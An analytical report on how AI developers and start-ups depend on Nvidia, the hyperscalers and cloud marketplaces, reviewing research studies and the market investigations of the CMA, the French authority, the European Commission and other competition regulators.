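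The suppliers also depend on the developers. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment makes up about 19 percent of the business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract but hasn't yet delivered. A cloud company would be foolish to press such a customer so hard that it failed. This dependence protects OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a small start-up with a few thousand dollars of credits.

Sales are harder to diversify than compute suppliers. EconoTimes reports that the hyperscalers' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11 percent in 2023. Some of those customers would surely buy directly without the marketplaces, so 48 percent overstates how much revenue Anthropic would lose if it left them. But Anthropic came to rely much more on a few of its compute suppliers to reach customers over the same years that it added more suppliers.

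## Studies tracing the suppliers of start-ups and smaller cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are much richer than other AI start-ups, so their contracts don't show how the rest get their computing power. Several researchers have therefore traced whose chips, clouds and money other companies use. Margarida Silva traced the suppliers of twelve developers of generative AI for *The real winners of the AI Race*, which the Dutch non-profit SOMO published in July 2025. Researchers looked at eleven AI companies in the European Union for the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024). Saari and Wu studied 19 companies that rent out AI computing in Europe as alternatives to the hyperscalers. Kim and Widder (2025), in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, traced the investments that Google, Microsoft and Amazon made in start-ups.

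| Study | Companies or deals | How the researchers chose them | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMO | 12 generative-AI start-ups | The most valuable | Public sources and questions to companies |
| AI Now Institute | 11 EU AI companies | Prominence | Public sources on each company's clouds, then on those clouds' chips |
| Saari and Wu | 13 neoclouds and 6 older cloud companies | Market position, recent announcements and place in EU policy debates, checked with experts | Public data from November 2025 |
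| Kim and Widder | Start-up investments by three cloud companies | Deals on record | Crunchbase, an investment database |

These researchers are not fully independent of AI Now. Saari is a policy fellow there and co-wrote the chapter that describes the eleven companies, and Silva co-wrote another chapter of the same report. But others can check much of what they found, such as which cloud a company uses.

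### Twelve generative-AI start-ups

Silva found that eleven of the twelve start-ups used Nvidia chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. SOMO presents all three numbers as evidence that start-ups are "highly dependent" on Big Tech. *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns* (Armangau, 2025), a Euronews article, reported the Nvidia figure but changed "use" to "rely on". Some of the start-ups also used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the smaller designer Cerebras. According to SOMO, these seem to complement Nvidia's chips rather than replace them, but it gives no figures for how much the start-ups used each kind.

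The Nvidia count would be high even if developers had no preference for Nvidia, because its chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If a developer picked two computing clusters at random, each with a 66 percent chance of containing Nvidia chips, the chance of using Nvidia at least once would be 1 − 0.34², or 88 percent. With three clusters it would be 96 percent. The actual count is eleven out of twelve developers, or 92 percent, so it adds little to the sales figures, and it doesn't show whether any of the eleven could manage without Nvidia.

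The cloud count has a similar weakness. SOMO describes three start-ups that tried alternatives to renting from a hyperscaler:

- xAI built its own data centre in Memphis, but also rented from Amazon and Oracle.
- Aleph Alpha, a German developer, built a small data centre and rented more capacity from Oracle, Stackit and Hewlett-Packard Enterprise.
- Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, but trained StarCoder on Amazon's machines.

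SOMO counts ten of the twelve start-ups as relying on a hyperscaler, so at least one of these three must be among the ten. It apparently includes some companies that also have other sources of computing.

A count of this kind also doesn't show changes in bargaining power. OpenAI would still be one of the ten, even though its terms with Microsoft have changed. When Silva was writing, Microsoft had the right of first refusal whenever OpenAI wanted more cloud capacity. OpenAI has since signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI money loop*, and Microsoft has given up most of its exclusive rights.

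The finding about sales is more persuasive. Only three start-ups did not have their models on the hyperscalers' platforms. Two of them, Inflection and Adept, had lost most of their staff and sold their intellectual property to Microsoft and Amazon respectively. The third, Aleph Alpha, had stayed off the platforms by choice and later gave up on large models. SOMO also cites research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on how the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives. The EU institutions had a cloud contract with Amazon, so the Parliament could choose only among models on Amazon's platform.

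Twelve companies are a tiny part of the industry. The dataset behind interface's *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* contains 24,468 active AI start-ups in the EU, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The most valuable generative-AI companies tend to train large models, so they need far more computing power than most. Many of the others probably build products on someone else's model and don't rent chips. They may depend on a model developer as much as the most valuable companies depend on their suppliers of computing power.

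### European start-ups and handover blindness

The AI Now researchers found "some diversity" in where their eleven European companies got computing power. Some combined public and private machines, used several clouds at once or rented from neoclouds. Most of the clusters they used contained Nvidia GPUs. But the AI Now Institute's *Methodology for EU AI Startup Market Analysis* explains that the researchers often didn't know how many of each chip a cloud provider had. They also expected any provider they had missed to use the same hardware as a company's known providers. This expectation is reasonable because moving code between chips is expensive, but it assumes some of the lock-in the study is supposed to document.

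They argue that this diversity disappears as companies grow, citing Mistral's partnership with Microsoft and the Finnish developer Silo AI's decision to offer its Viking models on Google's cloud. Saari and Wu report, however, that Mistral now rents out computing power itself and has borrowed $830 million for a 44-megawatt data centre near Paris. Nvidia is supporting this expansion, so Mistral may be becoming somewhat less dependent on hyperscalers but more dependent on Nvidia.

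Saari and Wu use the term "handover blindness" for a gap in European policy. Governments pay for public supercomputers, such as Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland, where developers can train models. But a finished model needs servers that respond quickly to users at any hour, and developers mostly rent these from US hyperscalers. So European taxpayers help pay for training, while American companies earn money each time someone uses the model. Silo AI, for example, trained Viking on LUMI before offering it through Google.

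*How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) explains why European clouds find it hard to take over this work. The leading proprietary models are mostly available only through the hyperscalers, so European clouds are left with open-weight models. To serve a very large one, a cloud company has to reserve expensive GPUs before it knows whether customers will come. Unlike a hyperscaler, a small cloud company can't use idle GPUs for its own products. In June 2026 the largest model at the German company IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had last led its field in mid-2024. France's Scaleway had a model that was near the frontier in late 2025.

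This explanation is plausible, but Saari and Wu show the handover in a diagram and don't count the models that went through it. Public training also seems rare among the leading developers, since Bloom was the only model in SOMO's sample that used a public machine. If few important models start on public computers, Europe loses little from the handover today, though it could lose more as the EU builds bigger public computers. European policymakers are still discussing to what extent those new centres may also run inference.

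### Neoclouds, Nvidia and their largest customers

About 78 percent of the cloud companies in Saari and Wu's sample had strategic partnerships with Nvidia. That figure fits 14 of 18 companies slightly better than 15 of 19, so they may have lacked information on one of the 19. They say the partnerships bring preferential access to chips and sometimes an investment. But they chose companies partly for their recent public announcements, and small cloud companies are likely to announce a partnership with Nvidia, so the sample may include too many partners. Nvidia also has 385 partners in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so partnership isn't very exclusive. Saari and Wu call their research exploratory and warn against treating the sample as a full picture of the market.

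Their account of how neoclouds finance themselves is better evidence of dependence. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, which bought Nvidia chips and then borrowed against them to buy more. Nvidia also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. Nvidia releases a new product every 12 to 18 months, which lowers the value of chips that neoclouds are still paying for. In May 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Cloud Lepton, which lets customers rent computing capacity from many clouds. This helps small clouds find customers but also makes them easier to replace.

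Kaltheuner and Saari point out that Nvidia has its own reason to keep neoclouds in business, which is to rely less on its few largest US customers.

Many of the largest neoclouds also depend on the hyperscalers as customers. Saari and Wu, citing the technology commentator Ed Zitron, write that Microsoft contracts and computing for OpenAI make up 62 to 77 percent of CoreWeave's $5.25 billion revenue. The percentages match CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus, in which Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of 2024 revenue and the two largest customers together for 77 percent. But CoreWeave's 2024 revenue was $1.9 billion. The $5.25 billion is the midpoint of the 2025 forecast that CoreWeave gave investors in August 2025. The study therefore seems to apply the 2024 percentages to expected 2025 revenue. The second-largest customer in 2024 was also probably not OpenAI, since OpenAI and CoreWeave announced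 their first big contract in March 2025.

The criticism of CoreWeave still holds despite these mistakes. CoreWeave depends heavily on Microsoft, which provides 62 percent of its revenue and runs a competing cloud. Saari and Wu also repeat Zitron's estimate that CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda would have only $1 billion of revenue between them without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. This estimate is harder to check because Lambda was a private company in 2025.

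Neoclouds want such customers because idle chips lose money. Saari and Wu give the example of a $40,000 GPU that becomes obsolete in two years, and say the owner must rent it out nearly all the time to break even. The chip costs $2.28 for each hour of those two years. At the neocloud price of $4.25 per chip-hour, the owner recovers the purchase price by renting it out 54 percent of the time, but must also cover electricity, interest and staff. At $2 an hour, closer to what very large customers pay, the owner can't recover the purchase price even by renting the chip out all the time. Two years is also the short end of the two-to-six-year range Saari and Wu give for AI hardware. Their claim is true of cheap bulk contracts and chips that age quickly, but an owner with better prices or longer-lived chips can break even with more idle time.

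Hyperscalers can promise to pay for capacity years ahead whether or not they use it, which makes lenders more willing to finance the chips. They also pay less for space. Saari and Wu estimate from datacenterHawk's figures that European data-centre landlords charge hyperscalers about 25 percent less than other wholesale customers and 50 percent less than retail ones. Some of this gap may be an ordinary discount for large orders, but smaller clouds still face a higher price, which would not appear in a list of partnerships.

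It is unclear how much demand exists outside this group. Saari and Wu cite an estimate by the data-centre company Equinix that the non-hyperscaler market for AI computing will be worth €12 billion by 2030. CoreWeave alone expected about $5 billion in 2025, so the estimate looks too low unless it leaves out the biggest contracts. TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* forecasts $180 billion for 2030, but its definition of a neocloud includes OpenAI and its chatbot subscriptions.

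Saari and Wu's argument that public money may end up helping hyperscalers rests on one Italian project. In May 2025 the European Investment Fund and an Italian state bank put €200 million into a data-centre fund. Two days later the fund's builder, Apto, announced a €3.4 billion site near Milan. Apto named no customer, but Saari and Wu inferred that it was a US hyperscaler because of the site's size and because Apto specialises in building for such companies. They acknowledged they couldn't confirm this, and the investment fund sent them only limited information after they had finished writing. A month after their study appeared, Kaltheuner and Saari cited the project as an example of European initiatives partnering with large AI companies, without repeating the caveat.

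### DeepL's move to Amazon

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, once seemed to show that a European AI company could do without the hyperscalers. It develops its own models and made processing on its own servers a selling point. In February 2026 it began selling through AWS Marketplace, the online shop of Amazon Web Services, according to FutureCIO's *DeepL launches on AWS Marketplace to provide AI translation power* (2026). Herbig reported in *DeepL* that from 20 May the company would stop processing customer data exclusively on its servers in Germany and Iceland. Customers who objected could stay until the end of their current billing period, or the end of the year at the latest.

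Kaltheuner and Saari explain DeepL's decision by the structure of the market. DeepL's multinational customers want the same service everywhere, and Amazon has data centres around the world. DeepL was also moving into live speech translation, where delays matter more than in document translation. Building its own data centres would have meant taking on debt shortly before a planned stock-market listing. AWS Marketplace also lets DeepL reach companies that already buy software through Amazon. Kaltheuner and Saari infer part of this, writing that more debt "would likely have faced resistance" and that access to customers "likely drove the decision".

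In its own account, DeepL also mentions fast service worldwide, speech translation and AWS Marketplace. It says it needs to handle peaks in demand and wants to let customers choose the country where it processes their data. It does not mention debt. It tells customers that encryption prevents Amazon from reading their data in any usable form.

Latency is a problem for speech. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a customer 10,000 kilometres from the server waits at least a tenth of a second for a round trip. Two people in conversation might notice that delay, especially once the translation itself adds more, though someone translating a contract won't. DeepL (2026) launched its speech product on 16 April, about a month before the change took effect. But distance can't explain why DeepL also uses Amazon alongside its own servers inside Europe. The need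 to handle peaks in demand is a likelier reason.

Kaltheuner and Saari write that no European cloud could have given DeepL what it needed, yet they reject the conclusion that Amazon "simply offers a better product". The people interviewed in *‘Europe is a digital colony’* (Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders, 2026) disagree about this. Benjamin Erhardt, a venture investor in Munich, credits Amazon's competitive service. Richard Van Anholt, whose start-up helps customers run AI on European infrastructure, thinks OVHcloud and Hetzner are big enough, but says DeepL would need more engineers and other resources to use them. Cristina Caffarra, who chairs the EuroStack campaign for European infrastructure, says other companies are leaving the hyperscalers.

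Both explanations seem partly right. A cloud with data centres in Asia is a better product for a company with customers there. But AWS Marketplace is valuable mainly because of the customers Amazon already has, and a rival can't match that by building better servers. Still, DeepL was selling on the marketplace three months before it moved existing customers' data, so access to it alone apparently didn't force the move.

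Neither account gives the length of DeepL's commitment to Amazon, the amount it must spend or the work it would take to leave. DeepL still has its own models and European servers, so leaving Amazon should be easier in Europe than in the United States or Asia, where DeepL uses only Amazon's infrastructure.

### Investments, credits and cheaper clouds

Kim and Widder found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were each the sole investor in 53 to 57 percent of the deals they joined. They argue that start-ups in these deals risk heavy financial dependence on a cloud company. But more than half of Google's and Microsoft's deals came through accelerators, programmes that give young companies advice, contacts, cloud credits and some capital. A company that runs its own accelerator will often be the only investor on record, even if it gives each start-up very little. Accelerators don't explain Amazon's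 figure, since only about a quarter of its deals came through them.

Their $250 billion total also needs care, because it covers all the funding the three companies "participated in", including what other investors contributed. If Google puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The AI Now researchers divided each round equally among its investors, so they would credit Google with $20 million if the round had five investors.

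Kim and Widder's claim that the three cloud companies invest in over a hundred times more deals than Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia doesn't fit their other numbers. They count 2,968 foreign investments by the three and describe these as just over half of the three companies' total, which must therefore be under 5,936. The other four made 80 foreign investments, so the ratio would be at most 74 even if they had made none in the United States. The difference is still very large, and the three cloud companies clearly reach many start-ups besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

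Small companies do have alternatives. Scaleway supplies computing power to several French developers, including Kyutai and H Company. Pleias, a French start-up that builds small models, told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that it runs mostly on European clouds, although its co-founder doubts this will work as the company grows.

A start-up could also cut its bill by about two-thirds by moving from a hyperscaler to a neocloud, at the on-demand prices that Saari and Wu take from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. It would usually still be using Nvidia chips, though.

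Credits help explain why many start-ups don't leave at first. According to Kim and Widder, Amazon offers generative-AI start-ups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers others. At the hyperscaler price of $98 an hour, that pays for one server for about four months. The same hours would cost $104,000 from a neocloud at $34 an hour, but the credits make them free at Amazon. Once the credits run out, a start-up that stays is either getting something worth the higher price or finding it too hard to move. Following start-ups from before their credits run out until afterward would test dependence much better than counting who uses Amazon, but none of these researchers tried it.

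## Competition authorities' market studies

Outside researchers can often find out which cloud a start-up uses, but they rarely see the contract or the bill. Competition authorities can sometimes demand both. In a market study, an authority examines how a whole market works without accusing any company of breaking the law. Several authorities have studied AI or cloud computing since 2022, and their findings are the nearest thing to an outside check on AI Now's factual claim. Some could compel companies to hand over documents, as the FTC did in its study of partnerships, while others had to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

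### The CMA on foundation models

In May 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began an initial review of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies can adapt to many tasks. The CMA had no power to compel answers in a review of this kind, so it relied on published research, meetings and information that companies agreed to send.

In its report that September, the CMA thought the market could turn out well if developers could get chips, data and skilled staff on reasonable terms, and if smaller or open-weight models stayed competitive. If only the largest models sold, and only a few companies could afford to build them, those companies might gain market power. The CMA did not predict which would happen. It proposed seven principles for the industry, including access to inputs and freedom to switch, but it couldn't enforce them.

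By April 2024 the CMA was much more worried. In its update paper, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it wrote that the sector was "developing in ways that risk negative market outcomes". It described three risks:

- Companies that control computing power, data or expertise could withhold them from rivals.
- Companies with strong positions in markets such as search, phones or office software could steer users towards their own models.
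- Partnerships with developers could strengthen the market power that large companies already have, or extend it to new markets.

The CMA called these risks interlinked, largely because the same companies could be behind all of them. A company that dominates search may lose customers if people start asking a chatbot instead, which gives it a reason to hold back the chatbot's developer. If it also runs a cloud service, it can do so by making computing power harder for the developer to get.

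The CMA also found "an interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships, some of them investments, involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. This number is a poor measure of dependence. A footnote lists eight of the deals between cloud companies and developers: OpenAI's with Microsoft, Anthropic's and Cohere's with both Google and Amazon, and Mistral's with all three. If Mistral had dealt only with Microsoft, there would be two fewer deals on the list, but Mistral would probably have been more dependent.

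The CMA's tone hardened mainly because the large companies had become active at more stages of the supply chain. Microsoft had put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, Google had put Gemini into its office software, and both were selling other developers' models through their clouds. Microsoft had also just hired Inflection's chief executive and other staff. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said in a speech on the day of the update that the authority had started out curious and now had "real concerns".

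Other evidence in the update was more reassuring. Developers had released over 120 foundation models in about six months, bringing the known total to more than 330. Google and Anthropic said their newest models matched or beat GPT-4 on some benchmarks. The CMA saw signs that the chip market might be diversifying, and described several developers as "competing intensely" for investment and talent. It reported no case of a cloud company refusing computing power to a developer in order to protect the cloud company's own model.

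The CMA was therefore warning about the structure of the industry before anyone had shown harm. Parliament was about to give it new powers over large digital companies, and the CMA named computing power, search and office software among the areas where it might use them. That may explain some of the urgency of its warning.

The CMA did not find that any company had market power in foundation models, or that any of the 90 partnerships was harmful. It accepted that partnerships might be essential to independent developers' success and said it had to judge each one on its facts. But it suspected that companies had structured some deals to avoid merger control.

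### The French opinion on generative AI

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined chips and cloud credits more closely in an opinion of 28 June 2024. The authority can open such an inquiry on its own initiative, but it can't use an opinion to decide whether a particular company has broken the law. It questioned companies and held a public consultation, to which about 40 parties and ten associations responded.

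The French authority found that companies that want to build models face high barriers to entry because they need specialised chips, large amounts of data, scarce engineers and a great deal of money. It warned that chip suppliers could fix prices, restrict supply, impose unfair terms or discriminate between customers. The authority did not say in the opinion that Nvidia had done any of these things.

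The authority was particularly concerned about CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that developers had come to need. That description is a little circular, since Nvidia wrote CUDA for its own GPUs. The authority did not measure what it costs a developer to move to another chip, and the large TPU orders since then suggest its concern applies mainly to smaller companies.

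The authority also worried about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, because Nvidia can favour companies it partly owns when it allocates scarce chips. But Nvidia wants alternatives to the hyperscalers, so the investments could increase competition between clouds even as they make the clouds more dependent on Nvidia.

On cloud credits, the French authority thought the hyperscalers were using lock-in practices more intensively to attract AI start-ups. The CMA reached a milder conclusion a year later in its *Summary of final decision* (2025), which closed its investigation of cloud services. It acknowledged that smaller cloud providers might be unable to match the credits. It did not think credits were harming competition "at present", but said they could if they grew or changed in scope.

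The French authority was looking for risks to AI start-ups, while the CMA had to decide whether credits harmed competition in cloud services as a whole. Credits worth $300,000 can easily determine where a new AI company builds its product and still be trivial in a national market worth billions.

The French authority saw benefits in minority investments, which give start-ups money and computing power. But it thought they could weaken competition between the investor and the start-up, give the investor sensitive information or tie the start-up to its services. It said the public knew too little about these investments, and suggested that the European Commission ask the largest digital companies to disclose their minority stakes when they report acquisitions. The FTC's study, published seven months later, supplied much of the missing detail for three partnerships.

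### Market shares and profits in cloud services

The French authority had already studied cloud services in an inquiry that began in January 2022 and led to an opinion in June 2023. It put Amazon's share of French revenue from cloud infrastructure and platforms at 46 percent in 2021 and Microsoft's at 17 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together captured 80 percent of the growth in French spending on public cloud services that year. The authority identified risks including fees for moving data out, technical obstacles to migration and software licences that favour the seller's own cloud.

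Amazon's and Microsoft's French shares alone give an HHI of 46² + 17² = 2,405. This is well above the 1,653 calculated from the worldwide shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in early 2023, partly because Amazon's lead was much larger in France.

The British investigation had stronger powers. In a market investigation, an independent panel can require companies to supply documents and financial data, and can impose remedies, including the forced sale of part of a business. Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the market for 12 months before referring it to the CMA, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* dates the referral to 5 October 2023 and the final decision to 31 July 2025.

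The CMA divided the cloud market into infrastructure services, which rent out basic resources such as processors and storage, and platform services, which provide tools for building and running software. It reported market shares as ranges, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, can only be calculated as a range.

| Company | Share of infrastructure services, 2024 (percent) | Share of platform services, 2024 (percent) |
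|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30 to 40 | 20 to 30 |
| Amazon | 30 to 40 | 10 to 20 |
| Google | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| HHI from these three alone | 1,825 to 3,300 | 525 to 1,400 |

The CMA's shares are for a market covering the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, though news reports usually call them British. Even at the bottom of the range, concentration in infrastructure services exceeds the US threshold of 1,800. AI Now's phrase "Microsoft, Google, or Amazon" groups the two leaders with Google, which has a much smaller share.

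The CMA examined profits as well as market shares. It found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" on cloud services for several years, and concluded that each had significant market power. AI Now's texts contain no evidence this strong, because outsiders can't see a single division's accounts in enough detail.

Evidence on prices was mixed, with some services becoming more expensive and others cheaper. The CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, out of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024. It chose the 5 percent as an illustration, not an estimate of overcharging.

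### Why so few customers switch

Fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the CMA. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they generally spend most of their cloud budget with one.

Such a low switching rate could mean that customers are stuck or that they are content. Cloud companies might also compete hard for new business even if existing customers never leave, particularly since spending has grown by nearly 30 percent a year. The CMA checked for this in data on new customers, new revenue and capacity, and concluded that Microsoft and Amazon were likely to keep their lead. It also found obstacles to leaving. The clouds have different features and interfaces, staff trained on one may not know another, and providers charge egress fees when customers move data out.

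Egress fees are probably a minor obstacle for AI developers that work mostly with text. A token is about four characters, so the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek V3 would fill roughly 60 terabytes. At a hypothetical fee of 8 cents per gigabyte, moving them would cost just under $5,000, compared with $5.6 million for training. The fee would matter more to a developer of video models or a hospital with a large archive and a small computing budget.

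The CMA also examined committed spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. It found that these agreements were widespread and could influence where customers put their work, but that rival clouds could profitably compete against them. It concluded that the agreements did not harm competition in their current form. This is some evidence against the idea that spending commitments are anticompetitive in themselves, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, which came with investments, harm competition.

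### AI in the cloud decision

The CMA found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all strong in AI computing and that other cloud providers were significantly weaker, but it concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics" of cloud services. Customers seldom chose a cloud provider for its AI features, and sales of access to models were still a small part of the three companies' business. The CMA expected AI to become more important.

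The CMA's decision is easy to misapply to AI Now's argument, which is about model developers. The CMA asked whether AI was changing competition in cloud services generally, and gave little weight to rented AI chips because only a few customers, mainly model developers, used them. It found that Amazon and Microsoft have market power over ordinary cloud customers, but left open whether they have it over model developers.

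The CMA observed that renting AI chips is no substitute for renting ordinary cloud infrastructure, so a company that offers only AI chips puts little competitive pressure on Amazon's wider business. Saari and Wu distinguish the two kinds of cloud for technical reasons, and the CMA made a similar distinction from the customers' perspective. A neocloud could therefore take a lot of AI business from the hyperscalers without making the general cloud market more competitive.

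### Microsoft's software licences

The CMA's most detailed finding about conduct is that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for software such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. Many businesses depend on these products and want to run them in the cloud.

Suppose Microsoft sells a licence to a customer of its Azure cloud for £80 and charges Amazon £100 for the same licence. Amazon then has to charge its customers more than Microsoft does, or match Microsoft's price and lose £20 on each licence. Microsoft also withholds some products from other clouds, and customers usually can't take licences they already own to Amazon or Google.

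The CMA concluded that these practices weaken Amazon and Google as competitors. Customers use some of the products disproportionately on Azure, and the CMA thought the licensing terms were at least part of the reason. Amazon's and Google's profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure, meaning conduct that weakens rivals without driving them out, though the CMA said margins could not prove it.

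This supports AI Now's concern that companies can carry power from one market into another. It fits less well with the idea of Big Tech as a single group that smaller companies depend on, because the rivals Microsoft handicapped were two of the richest companies in the world.

### Voluntary changes in Britain

The panel recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud services, but did not impose remedies itself. This designation, under a 2024 law, lets the CMA write binding rules for a particular company. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies, complained in *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* that even after the board approved an investigation, any real intervention would probably be another 12 to 18 months away.

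Microsoft and AWS both rejected the CMA's decision (ITPro, *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*). Microsoft argued that investment and AI had made the cloud market more competitive than ever, and objected that the recommendations did not cover Google.

In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to open a cloud investigation for the time being. It accepted voluntary changes from Microsoft and Amazon, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out. Customers who switch even one service get at least 180 days to move their data out for free, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost for transfers between them. Both companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to rivals' data centres and to consider rivals' requests for better technical links.

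Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* calls the commitments non-binding, which is accurate in that the CMA can't enforce them. But customers can enforce the terms on data transfers, because both companies agreed to write them into customers' contracts.

The CMA was not responsible for all of these changes. It lists some of them as following the EU's Data Act, which already required cloud companies to make switching easier. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Google said the 60-day window in its switching programme was long enough to cover the Act's various deadlines. In the same appendix, the CMA redacted Amazon's reasons for offering free transfers. The changes announced in March 2026 look more like a response to British pressure. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to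 support customer choice* (2026) presents them as addressing issues that the CMA had raised.

Competitors disagreed about the outcome, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, said that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition wanted the CMA to act swiftly if Amazon and Microsoft failed to keep their promises. The coalition's members include Google, which gains from almost any restriction on the two market leaders.

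The board found no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that the proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA wants to examine early on how Microsoft licenses software to other clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

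The CMA is closer to binding rules on the use of existing products to steer customers towards a company's own AI than on the other two risks in the 2024 update. AI Now writes much more about chips and data centres than about office software.

The CMA also checked progress on cloud in October. Amazon and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, but the CMA wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and move systems between clouds. In November it sent a technical questionnaire on both issues, with replies due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

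Amazon welcomed the October update and said it had kept investing in tools that work across clouds. Microsoft disputed the proposal on business software, saying that all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable. Stanciuc writes that Microsoft also welcomed a finding that its position in cloud did not warrant designation. However, Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full cloud investigation under review.

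### The European Commission's designations

The European Commission has gone further than the CMA on cloud. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes special duties on very large digital platforms. They are the first gatekeepers in cloud computing, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission had opened its investigations on 18 November 2025 and sent the companies its preliminary view in June 2026.

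The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) normally identifies gatekeepers by their size and how many consumers and businesses use them. Counting users works poorly for cloud services because one customer may be a bank that serves millions of people. The European Commission therefore used a qualitative assessment of factors such as lock-in and switching costs, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

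The Commission consulted customers, rival clouds and software companies. It found that Amazon and Microsoft are the two largest clouds in the EU and that proprietary technical features make them hard to leave. It also said that both had held leading positions for nearly two decades. That overstates Azure's record, since Microsoft opened it to paying customers in 2010.

The European Commission found that large investments in AI services reinforce the two companies' position. The CMA had said in July 2025 that AI was not yet changing competition much. Both findings may be right, because the CMA expected AI to matter more over time and the Commission decided 16 months later. But the Commission's announcement contains no figures on AI, so outsiders can't yet test its finding.

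*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has an interest in bringing a rival under the same rules, but its objection is reasonable for AI. Google has a small share of general cloud services but, by Epoch AI's estimate, the largest share of the world's AI computing capacity, so an authority that wanted to regulate computing power for AI would be very unlikely to exclude it.

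Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. It isn't clear how much will change, because the EU wrote many of the law's obligations with consumer platforms in mind. In November 2025, the Commission opened a third investigation into whether the obligations suit cloud services.

### The OECD, Japan and South Korea

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published papers for competition officials on AI, cloud services and, in 2025, AI infrastructure. It describes several stages of the supply chain as highly concentrated and warns about entry costs and links between companies at different stages. It can't compel companies to provide data, so it relies mostly on published research and information from its members' authorities. Its papers help readers compare countries but add little new evidence about any one company.

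Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper on generative AI in October 2024 and a fuller report in June 2025. The commission covered similar risks to the British and French authorities, including restricted access to inputs and the tying of AI to other products, but was less alarmed. It gave more attention to model developers entering the market, including Japanese companies that build smaller Japanese-language models, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. According to the CMA, the commission has since begun examining whether Microsoft restricts customers' and rivals' ability to combine Azure with other providers' services. The CMA also mentions a Brazilian investigation of Microsoft.

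South Korea's Fair Trade Commission found a much more concentrated cloud market than the European authorities did. Its December 2022 study put Amazon's 2021 share at 62 percent, Microsoft's at 12 percent and that of Naver, a Korean internet company, at 7 percent, which gives an HHI of about 4,040. But Amazon's share had been about 78 percent in 2019, so concentration was falling quite quickly. Naver also ranked third, which no European company does in the CMA's data.

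### How independent the evidence is

When authorities and campaigners agree, they may all be repeating one source. For example, Koh attributes the claim that Nvidia has about 80 percent of the market to unnamed industry estimates. The Japanese authority used about the same figure for GPUs in 2024, apparently also from published estimates, so neither independently confirms the other.

Much of what people say about cloud market shares also comes from one company, Synergy Research Group, which sells market data. The worldwide shares in Vipra and Myers West's guide match its estimates for early 2023, and the European shares that Saari and Wu cite match its estimates for a later year. If Synergy defines the market badly, both sets of figures will be wrong in the same way.

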